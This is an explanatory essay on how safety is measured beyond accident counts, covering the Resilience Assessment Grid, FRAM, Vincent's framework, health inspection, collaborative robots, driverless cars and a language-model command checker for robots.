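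Repeated ratings of one department are easier to interpret than a comparison between several. If the same people answer the same questions twice, a generous rater is probably generous both times, so the change between the two ratings is still informative. Two hospitals have different raters and often different questions. The choice of raters also affects the results within one department. In a neuroanaesthesia department that Patriarca describes, trainees gave higher ratings than senior staff on a question about research because they took part in more of it. If more trainees had answered the next survey, the average would have risen even if the department had not changed. Chuang and colleagues say that the grid was never meant for comparing units, but they acknowledge that hospitals might use their version this way, which they call "not ideal".

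### Systemic potentials management

EUROCONTROL's 2021 white paper *The Systemic Potentials Management* adapts the grid for managing change, such as introducing new automation. In *How to Measure and Manage Systemic Potentials*, Hollnagel (2020) compares management to travelling, which requires knowing one's position, one's destination and how to get there. The chart of current ratings shows the position. Managers can draw a second outline to show the destination, with high targets only on the axes that matter most to them.

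The method separates background questions, which analysts ask once, from foreground questions, which they repeat. A background question might be why the designers of a system chose certain warning signals. Foreground questions concern how people are working now, and EUROCONTROL suggests asking a small, stable group every three to six months. It compares the resulting series of charts to time-lapse photography, because the series can show changes in an organisation that are too slow to notice from day to day.

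One of its examples is software that plans the order in which aircraft arrive at an airport. The first round of questions should take place when controllers begin training, before the software goes live, with further rounds every few months for perhaps two years. Controllers may gain time for other work but gradually lose the skills the software has taken over. Repeated questions could alert managers to this loss much earlier than a count of collisions, which would almost certainly stay at zero throughout.

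EUROCONTROL also gives good advice on wording questions, telling analysts not to ask one unless they know how they will use the answer. A manager learns little about what to do if staff disagree that "The organisation learns from reported events", but the remedy is fairly obvious if they disagree that there are sufficient resources to write reports.

According to the paper, answers can be compared only with earlier answers from the same organisation, or between its departments, and the method is not measurement in Lord Kelvin's sense. The paper also argues that resilience will eventually have to be "completely dissociated from safety", because it concerns how well an organisation performs in general. In 2010 Hollnagel had written that a resilient organisation is also safe. If resilience also covers punctuality and profit, a rating can improve while the risk of injury stays the same.

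### FRAM and how variation spreads

A RAG chart may show that a department is poor at monitoring, but not how that weakness could affect a patient. Patriarca recommends FRAM for this. In FRAM, analysts divide work into functions, the activities that people or machines carry out, and draw each one as a hexagon with one of six aspects at each corner.

In Patriarca's example, an anaesthetist removes the patient's breathing tube after brain surgery and can then complete a report. The other details below are hypothetical.

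| Aspect | Meaning | Removing the breathing tube |
|---|---|---|
| Input | What starts the function | The patient is awake and breathing |
| Output | What the function produces | A patient without a tube |
| Precondition | What must be true beforehand | The muscle relaxant has worn off |
| Resource | What the function needs or uses up | An anaesthetist, a nurse, a suction device |
| Control | What guides or supervises it | The department's guideline |
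| Time | What limits its timing | The next operation is due to start |

The output of one function becomes an aspect of another. A small model of this task could have four functions:

- **Wake the patient.** Its output is the input for removing the tube.
- **Remove the tube.** Its output is a precondition for completing the report.
- **Complete the report.** Its output is a resource for the handover.
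- **Hand over to the recovery nurse.** Its output is a nurse who knows what care the patient needs.

The analysts next ask how each output varies on ordinary days. An output may come early or late, or be less precise than the next person needs. Suppose the operating theatre is behind schedule. The anaesthetist removes the tube correctly but starts on the next patient before finishing the report. The handover is a few spoken words, and nobody mentions a strong painkiller given at the end of the operation. When the patient complains of pain, the nurse gives another dose, and the patient's breathing slows dangerously.

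On most days the nurse would phone the anaesthetist first, and the late report would do no harm. In FRAM's terms, the call dampens the variation. But on this day the anaesthetist cannot answer, because the delay that held up the report has also brought forward the anaesthetist's next operation. Hollnagel calls it functional resonance when ordinary variations reinforce each other in this way. Once the hospital has found this combination, it could have the drug pump record doses automatically, so that the nurse no longer depends on the report.

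FRAM describes work but does not score its safety. A hospital whose diagram has forty hexagons is not necessarily more dangerous than one whose diagram has twenty, because the analysts may have gone into more detail. The diagram also does not show how often the late report and the unanswered phone will coincide.

### What people have used FRAM for

In *Framing the FRAM* (2020), Patriarca, Di Gravio and colleagues searched for everything published about FRAM in English up to August 2019 and narrowed 1,760 results to 193 documents. Aviation was by far the most common field, and health care was also prominent. Researchers had first used FRAM mainly to explain accidents, but most of the later growth came from studies of current work or planned systems. More than half of the documents drew on at least three sources of data, such as procedures, interviews and observation. This is reassuring for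 a method meant to capture work-as-done, although about 30 per cent relied on a single source.

Several research groups have tried to quantify their analyses. Some assign probabilities to variations and run thousands of simulations, and one group combines indicators into a single index of resilience. These figures can help analysts decide which connections to examine first, but they depend on the probabilities and weights the analysts put in.

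The review also covers comparisons with other methods. In a study of shipping, FRAM prompted participants to identify organisational hazards they had missed with a fault tree, a diagram of how component failures combine. Another study found that FRAM took more effort than a fault tree. A comparison of methods for analysing transfusion incidents, which included FRAM and Leveson's STAMP, found that none stood out. These studies concern what analysts notice and do not show that fewer people get hurt.

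The people who assess FRAM are often its developers. Thirteen authors contributed to 80 of the 193 documents reviewed. The reviewers had used the method for more than eight years on average, and Hollnagel co-wrote the review. Their experience helps them judge whether a study applied FRAM properly, but an outside team might have been more critical of the method.

### Agreement, stability and later harm

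A capacity rating would be a credible measure of safety if independent raters agreed on it, if it changed only when the organisation did, and if organisations with better ratings later harmed fewer people. Research on the RAG has mostly dealt with whether its questions are suitable.

Chuang and colleagues measured how far three reviewers agreed that the questions were relevant, important and clear, and report that kappa rose from 0.38 to 0.93. Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce, and 1 is perfect. These figures do not show whether two teams would give the same department the same scores. The trial interview involved four people from one department, and the researchers settled any disagreements over scores by discussion.

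Other studies have similar limits. *The application of resilience assessment grid in healthcare* (2022), a review, found mostly qualitative studies, with between four and 35 participants in each setting. Only four studies used the grid as a survey. *Quantifying resilience potentials in construction* (2025) reports that experts agreed on 36 questions, which 13 people on a building site then answered. The researchers calculated Cronbach's alpha, which shows whether answers to related questions rise and fall together. Thirteen people are too few for a precise figure, and even a high alpha could mean only that cheerful employees rate everything highly.

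The largest recent trial of a RAG questionnaire concerned the safety of hospital staff and had 404 participants from three public hospitals. A statistical analysis sorted the answers into four groups, which matches the number of potentials in Hollnagel's scheme. This is some evidence that staff distinguish between the potentials, but it is not evidence that any of them is related to injuries.

Safi, Thude and colleagues (2022), in *The resilient potential behaviours in an Internal Medicine Department*, came closer to testing stability. They sent the same 28 questions to 87 doctors, nurses and managers at a Danish hospital in January 2021 and again a year later. However, a department can change a great deal in a year, particularly during a pandemic. To find out whether the questionnaire itself is stable, researchers would need to repeat it after a few weeks, before the department had changed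 much.

No published study appears to test whether a higher RAG rating predicts fewer injuries or less harm to patients. More broadly, Iflaifel, Lim and colleagues (2020), in *Resilient Health Care*, reviewed 36 studies and found no "gold standard" for studying resilience in hospitals. They concluded that the existing tools had yet to be fully implemented.

Surveys of safety culture show that larger tests are possible. *The Safety Attitudes Questionnaire* (Sexton, Helmreich and colleagues, 2006) analysed answers from 10,843 health workers in 203 clinical areas across three countries. *Psychometric properties of the Norwegian version of the Safety Attitudes Questionnaire* (Deilkås and Hofoss, 2008) tested a translation on 1,911 staff in 47 hospital units and checked whether people's answers stayed similar when they completed it again. It describes the questionnaire as the only measure of safety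 culture that correlates with patient outcomes. A correlation does not prove that raising the score would protect patients, but no one has established even a correlation with outcomes for the RAG.

### The circle

The rarity of accidents makes capacity ratings attractive, but it also makes it hard to check the ratings against accidents. Suppose that airlines with poor ratings have one accident in 500,000 flights and airlines with good ratings have half that rate. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference, researchers would need about 25 million flights in each group. If each airline made 100,000 flights a year, they would have to follow 50 airlines for ten years, during which the airlines' managers, aircraft and ratings would all change.

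The grid's design makes this harder. Researchers would have to pool data from many airlines, and the ratings would have to mean the same thing at each one. But RAG questions are meant to be adapted to each organisation, and its developers advise against comparing the results. Adapting the questions gives managers more useful answers, but makes it almost impossible to find out whether the ratings predict accidents.

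Hospitals are a practical place to test whether the ratings predict harm, because harm there is common. A large hospital group could give the same twenty questions to 40 wards and then count medication errors and falls over the following year, adjusting for how ill the patients were. Even EUROCONTROL accepts comparisons between departments of one organisation. If wards with better ratings had no fewer errors or falls, managers might still find the questions useful for prompting discussion, but they should not present the ratings as evidence of safety.

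For rarer disasters, managers can test the capacity itself. An emergency department that says it can call in extra nurses within an hour can hold an unannounced drill and time their arrival. A drill does not require an accident, and it checks the rating against how staff perform instead of relying on their opinion of themselves. But it covers only the emergencies that someone thought to rehearse, and staff may perform differently in a real one. In *RAG*, a chapter of *Safety-II in Practice*, Hollnagel concedes that organisations will not always realise their potentials when needed.

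In his 2010 questions, Hollnagel asks how an organisation establishes the validity of its indicators, and he warns that people often choose leading indicators because of "spurious correlations". Managers who rely on the RAG should ask the same question about its ratings.

### Vincent's framework

Charles Vincent, a British psychologist who studies patient safety, avoids choosing between past harm and present capacity. He and his colleagues reviewed the research and drew up a framework of five questions, which *Developing and testing a framework to measure and monitor safety in healthcare* (2014) describes. The evidence in the last column is an illustration for a ward that gives blood transfusions:

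| Dimension | Question | Possible evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Past harm | Has care been safe in the past? | Patients harmed by transfusions, per 10,000 units of blood |
| Reliability | Are systems and processes reliable? | Share of blood tubes labelled at the bedside |
| Sensitivity to operations | Is care safe today? | Nurses on shift, and warnings from staff and families |
| Anticipation and preparedness | Will care be safe in the future? | Result of a drill for a failure of the laboratory's computers |
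| Integration and learning | Are we responding and improving? | Changes made after the last mix-up, and whether they lasted |

The last three overlap with Hollnagel's potentials to monitor, anticipate and learn, but staff have to consider them alongside harm and reliability. If a ward rates itself well prepared while more of its patients are getting the wrong blood, the contradiction is visible at once. Kuluski, Asselbergs and colleagues (2023), in *‘Safety is about partnership’*, argue that the framework suits both Safety-I and Safety-II. They used it to introduce interviews with 28 Canadian patients and caregivers, some of whom had information that staff lacked. One mother had written a single page for emergency departments on what her son was normally like, so staff could tell when something was wrong.

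People tend to measure past harm. When three organisations in Britain's National Health Service tried the framework, clinicians, managers and board members were most comfortable with the question about the past, for which they already had data on complaints and infection rates. *Measurement and monitoring patient safety in prehospital care*, a review of research on ambulance services and similar care, found that 38 of 52 studies measured past harm. It lists only three studies that covered three of the framework's five dimensions.

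Vincent's framework does not solve the validation problem, because a hospital's answers about its preparedness need the same evidence as a RAG rating. But the hospital also keeps counting harm, so it can eventually discover that it was overconfident in its preparations.

### Inspecting for Safety-II

Managers can use an unproven rating to start a conversation, but an inspector may need stronger evidence to justify closing a ward. ARPANSA, Australia's regulator for radiation and nuclear safety, treats the four abilities as a guide to self-examination. It encourages licence holders to build them and offers sample questions, such as whether daily procedures incorporate lessons from past events. If an inspector made a licence depend on the answers, staff would have a reason to improve their answers before improving the abilities themselves, much as bonuses for low injury rates encourage people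 to report fewer injuries.

In *Resilience and regulation, an odd couple*, Leistikow, who works for the Dutch Health and Youth Care Inspectorate, and Bal (2020) consider what Safety-II would require of health inspectors. They point out that inspectors can often recognise wrong care by the harm it causes, but the absence of harm does not necessarily mean that care went right. A surgeon and a patient may also disagree about what "right" means. Inspectors and hospitals would have to agree on a definition before anyone could report how often things go right.

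The Dutch inspectorate has tried a more open approach in care for disabled people. Providers write an annual report in any form they like. Inspectors use it to start a conversation, then visit to check whether daily work matches the report. Some providers have responded by writing guidelines for the reports, and Leistikow and Bal take this as a sign that these providers were uneasy without a fixed structure.

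Monitoring everyday care can also take more effort than it is worth. Dutch hospitals contribute to 22 national registries of treatments and results, and Leistikow and Bal credit these with improvements in quality. But a registry for Parkinson's disease closed in 2019 because it took too much work and the data were too poor to use.

Inspectors can change what organisations report. After the inspectorate required hospitals to offer peer support to staff involved in serious incidents, the share of investigation reports that mentioned it rose from 40 per cent in 2013 to 100 per cent in 2016. The figures do not show how many staff found the support useful, or whether some hospitals had only added a sentence about it to their reports.

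Leistikow and Bal see the greatest conflict between regulation and Safety-II in investigations. In one of their examples, a doctor ordered an ultrasound scan that nobody carried out, so the diagnosis was delayed and the patient died. Investigators following Safety-II would ask how such scans usually get done. The answer could help the hospital make the process more dependable, but a family that heard only this would probably think the hospital was avoiding responsibility. Leistikow and Bal want investigators to establish why this scan was missed as well, perhaps by using FRAM alongside a conventional inquiry. They conclude that regulation can probably never rest on Safety-II alone, because the public expects inspectors to step in when care is poor and the people providing it fail to learn from their mistakes.

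## Robots, automated vehicles and the people who work with them

Safety-II attributes success to the adjustments people make, so it is not obvious how it applies to automated work. In their white paper for EUROCONTROL, Hollnagel and his colleagues argue that engineers design machines to vary as little as possible, and that these machines work reliably only in stable surroundings. Where the surroundings keep changing, people have to compensate for the changes. In a packing hall, for instance, workers pick up fallen boxes, turn parts the right way round and restart the line when it jams. Hollnagel and his colleagues call this "buffer functionality", and find it ironic that people must adjust their work to suit machines.

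On this view, a company that removes its operators also removes the adjustments that kept its machines running. Hollnagel (2023) criticises, in a set of slides, the conventional belief that people are too imprecise, variable and slow, and that automation can compensate for them. He calls the habit of solving technological problems with more technology "solutionism".

### The tasks nobody could automate

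Hollnagel's main authority on automation is Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), she considered industrial plants that a computer runs until something goes wrong and an operator has to take over. Designers often automate a plant because they think its operators are unreliable. But they leave the operators every task they don't know how to automate, and may give little thought to how anyone will do this arbitrary collection of tasks.

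Taking over from the computer is one of these jobs. A practised operator brings a plant to a new setting with a few well-timed actions, while a beginner overshoots and has to correct. Operators who only watch a computer gradually lose this skill. They also lose track of what the plant is doing. Bainbridge noted that operators of manual plants might arrive up to half an hour early for their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator who suddenly has to take over has no time for that, and the plant is probably behaving strangely, so the task demands more skill than usual.

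Even highly motivated people can watch a display effectively for only about half an hour when very little happens on it. An alarm can take over the monitoring, but then somebody has to notice if the alarm fails. Managers sometimes make operators keep a log to hold their attention, but Bainbridge remarked that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. The computer can also hide a fault by correcting for its effects until it no longer can. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need an operator, may require the most spending on operator training.

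This creates a measurement problem much like the one with accidents. If operators have to take over once in five years, their record is almost no evidence of whether they still could. The plant's managers would have to test them on a simulator.

However, Bainbridge did not think a person should always be on hand to adjust things. If shutting down is simple and cheap, she wanted shutdown to be automatic. When a failure develops within seconds, she wanted a reliable automatic response. If engineers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought nobody should build the plant. Hollnagel and his colleagues quote her on leftover tasks, but her paper supports human adjustment less than the quotation suggests.

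### Who adjusts when the driver has gone

A driverless taxi has no operator to take over, so something else has to do everything a human driver does. Koopman and Widen point out that this involves much more than controlling the car. Drivers also deal with situations the manufacturer never thought of, notice when conditions such as a sudden downpour have become too much for the vehicle, make room for other people on the road, and obey the law.

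According to the 2013 EUROCONTROL paper, machines can work autonomously as long as "their environment is completely specified" and nothing varies unexpectedly. Hollnagel's description fits a welding robot much better than a driverless car, whose software adjusts to different conditions on each journey, slowing for a cyclist or edging around a parked van. The streets of San Francisco are not completely specified, yet Waymo's cars have driven more than 270 million miles there and in other cities with nobody at the wheel, and have had few serious crashes. If the paper's claim is meant to apply to every autonomous machine, it is wrong.

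The companies' remote staff make some of the remaining adjustments. In December 2025 a power cut turned off many of San Francisco's traffic lights, and a number of Waymo's cars stopped at junctions. Waymo said that its cars can treat an unlit signal as a four-way stop but sometimes send a request for a person to confirm, and that too many had sent requests at once. Koopman and Widen had raised the question of such a power cut in 2024. They also noted that companies cannot expand very far if their cars often need human intervention. Remote workers face the difficulty Bainbridge described, because they have to understand an unfamiliar street within seconds. Researchers have begun to study this work as a job in its own right. In *The work organization in teleoperated driving*, for example, Grabbe and Brettschneider study the work of people who drive vehicles from a distance.

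People nearby have to make the rest of the adjustments. When the software cannot handle a situation, the car usually stops, which resembles Bainbridge's automatic shutdown. The stop may delay the passenger by only a few minutes, but a fire crew behind the car may lose time it needs. By the end of August 2023, San Francisco's fire department had reported 74 incidents in which driverless taxis interfered with its work. Nobody showed definitively that any of them had harmed a person. Firefighters who had to work around a stopped car were making the adjustment its driver would once have made, but a count of crashes would include almost none of these incidents.

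### Speed, distance and force

Factory robots traditionally work behind fences, which keep people from getting in their way or being hit. A collaborative robot, or cobot, works near people without a fence. According to EU-OSHA, the European Union's agency for safety at work, 10 per cent of industrial workers in a 2024 European survey said their workplace used cobots. Most cobots still work beside people on separate tasks rather than sharing a task with them.

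The international standard for industrial robots, ISO 10218, has covered cobots in detail since its 2025 revision, which absorbed an earlier specification called ISO/TS 15066. EU-OSHA describes four methods of protecting workers, which a company can combine:

| Method | What the robot does | Can the person and the robot move at the same time? |
|---|---|---|
| Monitored standstill | Stops when someone enters the shared space | No |
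| Hand guiding | Moves only as the operator guides it, and stops on release | Yes, under the operator's control |
| Speed and separation monitoring | Slows down, takes another path or stops to keep a safe distance | Yes, but apart |
| Power and force limiting | Keeps any contact below set limits on force and pressure | Yes, and they may touch |

The safe distance between a robot and a person depends on how far both travel before the robot stops. Suppose a robot arm moving at 1 metre per second takes 0.1 seconds to react and 0.3 seconds to brake. In that time, a person walking towards it at 1.6 metres per second covers 64 centimetres. The arm covers 10 centimetres before it starts to brake and about 15 while braking, so it must start reacting when the person is 89 centimetres away, plus an allowance for sensor errors. If the arm moves at a quarter of the speed and brakes in 0.1 seconds, the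 distance before that allowance falls to 36 centimetres.

Force limits must account for the tool and the part of the body it might hit. A push that is harmless when a padded gripper spreads it over someone's palm could drive a screwdriver through the hand. The same robot can therefore be safe in one job and dangerous in another, so the company must assess each job separately.

These methods follow the conventional definition of safety as freedom from unacceptable risk, but they avoid the problem Hollnagel raises, that an absence of unacceptable outcomes leaves nothing to measure. An engineer can press a force sensor against a robot arm on the day it arrives and find out whether the arm exceeds the force limit, without waiting for an injury.

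In Fraunhofer IPA's *Safety Study AI Innovation Center* (2025), a survey by a German research institute, 53 per cent of participants considered current safety technology inadequate for robots without fences. They complained of its cost, the robots' limited awareness of their surroundings and difficulties in handling parts and tools. An Australian report, the Centre for Work Health and Safety's *Work health and safety risks and harms of cobots*, found that companies assess the risks inconsistently and that attention has traditionally gone to physical harm. Survey data from EU-OSHA link cobots with more intense work, less autonomy, more surveillance and more time working alone, none of which a force sensor can measure. The data do not establish that the robots are the cause, since companies that buy cobots may already have run their factories at a fast pace.

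### Analysing the whole job

Arie Adriaensen, a safety researcher who has worked in Leuven, Rome and Delft, has led several attempts to apply the methods of Hollnagel and Leveson to cobots. Adriaensen, Costantino and colleagues (2021) made the case for doing so in their review, *Teaming with industrial cobots*. They found that work on cobot safety had concentrated on limiting the robot's energy and keeping it away from people. The standards require a risk assessment but do not prescribe a method, and several researchers had complained that it was unclear how to do one.

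The review also criticises the usual way of dividing work between people and machines. Many designers still assign each task to whichever does it better, using a list that the psychologist Paul Fitts published in 1951. On that list, machines are better at tasks that need strength or tireless repetition, and people are better at improvisation and judgement. But giving one task to a robot changes the others. Someone who used to tighten bolts may now have to load the robot, watch it and clear its jams. Adriaensen and colleagues therefore recommend analysing the whole system, and tried three methods on a demonstration robot: STAMP, FRAM and EAST, which maps how tasks, people and information are connected.

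For a closer look at one of these methods, Adriaensen, Pintelon and colleagues (2021), in *An STPA Safety Analysis Case Study of a Collaborative Robot Application*, analysed a prototype with a heavy-duty arm on a wheeled platform. The platform has three modes:

- **Mode 1:** it drives itself from one task to the next.
- **Mode 2:** it stands still while the operator guides the arm by two handles.
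- **Mode 3:** it follows the operator's sideways steps during drilling into a concrete wall. The operator stands between the robot and the wall.

The researchers listed four losses to prevent: a failed mission, damage to the robot, injury to a person and damage to the surroundings. The hazards they identified included the robot coming too close to someone and the robot moving while the operator was picking something up. They then looked for unsafe commands from the module that drives the platform.

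In an invented example, an operator thinks the platform is in mode 2 and steps sideways to get a better view. The platform is in mode 3, so it follows and traps the operator's foot. The motors, sensors and software all work as designed, so a check of each component would find no fault. An analyst would find the danger by comparing the mode the operator had in mind with the robot's actual mode. The remedy might be a large coloured light for each mode. STPA can therefore deal with misunderstandings between people and machines without Safety-II. It also covers useful work, because the researchers counted a failed mission as a loss.

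### Robots in a warehouse

Adriaensen's group combined FRAM with interdependence analysis, a method for examining how people and robots rely on each other. For each point where one depends on the other, the analyst asks whether the dependent one can see what the other is doing, predict what it will do next and redirect it if necessary. Adriaensen, Berx and colleagues described the combination and tried it on a "hypothetical but credible" warehouse in *Interdependence Analysis in collaborative robot applications from a joint cognitive functional perspective* (2022).

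The group then applied it in a real warehouse, where workers collect goods for mobile robots that drive themselves between the shelves. Adriaensen, Pintelon and colleagues (2023), in *Systems-theoretic interdependence analysis in robot-assisted warehouse management*, began with the manuals and training material, which gave them work-as-imagined. They interviewed six operators and five supervisors or managers for seven hours in total, then watched the work for eight hours, including two hours in the part of the process that used no robots. Afterwards they interviewed two managers to check their model. Because of Covid restrictions, they saw some of the warehouse only by webcam.

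Part of the study examines how workers find robots that need help with an order. A waiting robot shows a green light. When a worker finishes with one robot, its screen shows the location of the nearest one waiting, and a monitor shows a map of all of them. Supervisors can also send workers to a busy area or a particular order. A worker who misses one cue can use another, although the green light is always needed as a final confirmation. Hollnagel hopes for this kind of finding. A manager considering removing the monitor to save money would learn that workers use it to find robots they cannot see.

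The other part concerns an accident. None of the people interviewed knew of a robot colliding with a person or an obstacle, but one robot had driven off some stairs. It happened in these steps:

1. Staff rearranged the shelves without updating the square QR codes that tell the robots where they are.
2. A robot needed to have its position reset, which a worker does by turning its reader towards a code. The code gave the wrong position.
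3. The robot drove to a staircase door, which staff had left open to improve ventilation during the pandemic.
4. Its laser scanner looks for obstacles and cannot detect a drop, so it registered nothing in the way.

Nobody was near the stairs. Adriaensen and colleagues conclude that none of these conditions would have caused the accident alone, and that people had no way to check the code. If the code had also included "aisle 7" in ordinary letters, the worker could have seen that it was on the wrong shelf.

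Readable codes are a sensible and cheap remedy. But the researchers are generous to the robot's designers when they say the scenario did not arise from inadequate design. Robot vacuum cleaners commonly have sensors that stop them at the top of the stairs. Such a sensor, or a gate across the staircase, would have stopped the robot whatever had caused it to lose its position. An analyst who started from the hazard of a robot driving over an edge would probably have thought of both. The researchers also knew about the accident before they modelled it, so the case does not show that FRAM would have revealed the danger in advance.

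They acknowledge that they paid little attention to the many exchanges between workers and robots that went well, which is surprising because their method is associated with Safety-II. Covering every function in the warehouse in the same detail would have taken several analysts from different fields a long time.

### Fifteen companies and the missing result

The group also used the Resilience Assessment Grid to assess how well organisations manage their cobots. For *Resilience Potentials for Health and Safety Management in Cobot Applications*, Adriaensen, Bernabei and colleagues (2023) sent a questionnaire to 15 companies. The companies paid more attention to the machine than to the setting in which people used it. They failed to monitor several relevant risks and relied heavily on the manufacturer's data.

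Relying on the manufacturer matters because the danger depends on the job. A manufacturer can state how hard the arm pushes, but does not know that a customer has fitted a sharp tool or put the robot beside a narrow walkway. The researchers attribute the weakness mainly to a lack of formal methods and guidance, and report that the grid helped the companies find things to improve. Fifteen companies are too few to show whether those with better ratings have fewer injuries among their workers.

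| Study | Where the researchers applied the method | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Review with STAMP, FRAM and EAST, 2021 | A demonstration robot | Trial of the methods |
| STPA, 2021 | One controller of a prototype | Demonstration |
| FRAM with interdependence analysis, 2022 | A hypothetical warehouse | Demonstration |
| FRAM with interdependence analysis, 2023 | A working warehouse | Interviews, observation and one past accident |
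| RAG, 2023 | 15 companies that use cobots | Companies' answers to a questionnaire |

None of the five papers reports fewer injuries or better work as a result of the analysis. The warehouse would have been a good place to look for an effect, because robots there presumably need resetting fairly often. The company could have counted wrong positions before and after it introduced readable codes.

### When a better average is not enough

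The makers of driverless cars have plenty of results, and often use them to argue that their cars are safer than human drivers, which the industry calls a "positive risk balance". Koopman and Widen think this is insufficient. They also think "absence of unreasonable risk" is insufficient as companies usually apply it, by assessing the hazards of the car's own driving one at a time.

A total can conceal who gets hurt. They imagine cars that halve all road deaths but double the number of pedestrians killed. With invented figures, that could look like this:

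| Deaths in a year | Human drivers | Driverless cars |
|---|---|---|
| People in vehicles | 80 | 10 |
| Pedestrians | 20 | 40 |
| Total | 100 | 50 |

In this hypothetical example, the cars would save 50 lives a year, but pedestrians, who gained nothing from the change, could reasonably object. Waymo's record is different, since its rate of crashes with injured pedestrians is far below that of human drivers, which could only be established by counting pedestrians separately.

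Some conduct also seems unacceptable whatever its effect on the average. In San Francisco in 2023, another vehicle knocked a pedestrian into the path of a driverless taxi, which braked hard but still hit the person. After stopping, the taxi pulled over with the pedestrian trapped underneath. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* that the software misclassified the situation and its planning stage then chose to pull over instead of staying put. A single injury hardly changes a rate based on millions of miles, but a car that has just hit someone should not move off until its software has established where that person is.

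Koopman and Widen also discuss a driving system that its manufacturer had programmed to roll through stop signs at up to 5.6 miles an hour. They think the public would regard this as an unreasonable risk even if a study found that it prevented rear-end collisions, because the company had automated a breach of traffic law.

Koopman and Widen are also concerned about the number of rare hazards. ISO 21448, a companion to the main car standard, covers danger that comes from limited sensors or incomplete specifications rather than from malfunctions. It assumes that engineers can find enough of these problems before the cars go on sale. But if there were 10,000 different hazards and a car met each of them once in 100 million miles, a test of 10 million miles would reveal only about 950. If the engineers fixed all of those, about 9,050 would remain, and the cars would still meet one about every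 11,000 miles. This supports Hollnagel's view that designers cannot foresee everything, although Koopman and Widen conclude from it that companies must keep looking for hazards throughout the life of the car.

### Safety as a set of constraints

Koopman and Widen propose defining safety as meeting a set of constraints, which are limits that stakeholders place on risk or other aspects of the system. A car is acceptably safe if a safety case shows that it meets all of them. One constraint can be that the car's overall risk is lower than that of human drivers. Others might be that pedestrian deaths do not rise, that the car obeys traffic law, or that it clears the lane when a fire engine approaches.

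They also count harm to society outside the vehicle as a loss. Under this definition, a taxi that stops in front of a fire engine has a safety problem even without a collision. A driverless car that does nothing in a traffic lane obstructs others, so doing useful work and avoiding harm overlap much more here than in Hollnagel's idle factory.

The definition is still conventional in Hollnagel's sense, since most of the constraints are about what must not happen. Under this definition, as under Leveson's, a million punctual trips do not make up for one serious failure.

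Its weakness is that somebody has to choose the constraints. Koopman and Widen require companies to consider the people their cars affect, but do not say who decides if those people disagree. A rule against any rise in pedestrian deaths would keep the imaginary fleet off the road, and 50 more people would die each year. Koopman and Widen accept that constraints may reduce the overall benefit, and possibly even overall safety. They also count it as a safety problem that driverless taxis may draw passengers away from buses and trains, which are much safer than cars. This effect is real, but no engineer could design a popular taxi that avoided it. A city government is better placed to deal with it than someone writing a safety case.

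### Testing the argument while the car is in use

A safety case written before launch depends on claims that may turn out to be false, so UL 4600 requires companies to use safety performance indicators. Each indicator pairs a claim from the safety case with a threshold, which the company compares with data from the road. If the data cross the threshold, part of the argument for safety no longer holds.

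Suppose a company claims its cars are too slow to detect a pedestrian stepping off the kerb no more than once in 100,000 encounters. In two million encounters, it would expect at most 20 late detections. If the cars record 45, the claim is almost certainly false, because chance alone would produce that many only about one time in a million. The cars may have hurt no one and may still be safer than human drivers, but the company can no longer use this claim to argue that they are. It has to improve the detection or find a better argument.

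Such indicators provide much of what Hollnagel wanted from a measure, because they give information long before there are enough accidents to count. They also partly answer the complaint that leading indicators seldom have a proven link to injuries, because the company has to write down why late detection could lead to an injury, and critics can examine its reasoning. The reasoning may still be wrong, and an indicator cannot test a claim that nobody thought to make. A company whose safety case did not mention fire hoses would have no threshold for driving over them. It could cover some of these gaps with broader indicators, such as how often remote staff have to help or the emergency services complain.

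Researchers have begun to adapt the idea to factories. Buysse, Tloul and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Dynamic Safety Cases for Cobots*, derive indicators from the cobot standards and propose updating the safety case as the data come in. For example, an arm that took 15 centimetres to stop when new might need 22 after its brakes had worn, and an indicator could reveal this while the arm was still stopping before it reached anyone. Buysse and colleagues also propose a digital twin, a computer model that runs alongside the real robot, to reduce the remaining uncertainty. They say practical uses of such safety cases are still scarce.

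### Overtaking on a country road

Safety performance indicators check claims about the car, while FRAM can show what human drivers do that an automated system would have to take over. *Safety of automated driving*, a 2020 paper, applied FRAM to overtaking on a rural road, mainly to derive design recommendations. Overtaking suits the method because several drivers have to adjust to each other. The driver behind judges the gap, the driver in front may speed up or make room, and an oncoming driver may brake.

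Grabbe, Gales and colleagues (2021) compared human drivers with automation in a follow-up study, *Functional Resonance Analysis in an Overtaking Situation in Road Traffic*. They first modelled overtaking as it should happen, then revised the model after watching people in a driving simulator. They also used interviews to find out how each function varies. According to *Interaction between drivers and automated vehicles*, a summary on a website about FRAM, they concluded that developers should aim for adaptive automation that works with the driver, rather than full automation.

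This conclusion goes further than the evidence allows. A model of how people overtake can show what the software must be able to do, but not that the software will fail to do it. A car with a shared driver also brings back the problems that Bainbridge described, since the driver has to stay alert and keep in practice. Waymo's later results come from full automation, but they mostly concern city streets and provide little evidence about overtaking a lorry on a narrow country road.

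Members of the same group have acknowledged that such a model is hard to test. *Assessing the reliability and validity of an FRAM model* notes the lack of formal tests and tries one in a simulator using the overtaking model, which had only limited predictive power. In a talk, Grabbe (2023) concluded that researchers can calibrate a FRAM model but not validate it. They can adjust the model until it fits what they have seen, but cannot confirm that it will be right about a new situation. His reasons were that the functions interact in ways that are hard to prove by experiment, and that their outputs are relative, with no single value to measure.

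FRAM has a better claim to be useful for noticing omissions, since that use does not depend on whether the model predicts anything. In a case study in *Towards Identifying and Closing Gaps in Assurance of Autonomous Road Vehicles* (2020), a team used it to specify a service shared by several parties, colouring each function by who was responsible for it. While building the model, they noticed that the specification lacked several important functions and added them.

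### Robots that take orders in words

Newer robots can follow instructions in ordinary language, which a language model turns into code. Their designers cannot list every command in advance. Obi and colleagues built SafeGate to check commands and stop dangerous ones. Building on the machinery standard's idea of safety, they call a command safe if carrying it out leads to no foreseeable hazardous situation. The language model checks the task, the surroundings and the available information about the user for physical, psychological, operational and indirect harm. Fixed rules then determine whether the robot may proceed, must ask for more information or must refuse.

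A robot that refused every command would fully meet the definition of safety as the absence of unacceptable outcomes, as an idle factory does. Obi and colleagues therefore tested their system on 230 commands, some harmless and some defective, and report that it accepted far fewer defective commands while still accepting most harmless ones. They needed both results to show that the system was useful. This is a practical reason to count acceptable outcomes as well as unacceptable ones, and it doesn't require defining safety as the sum of the two.

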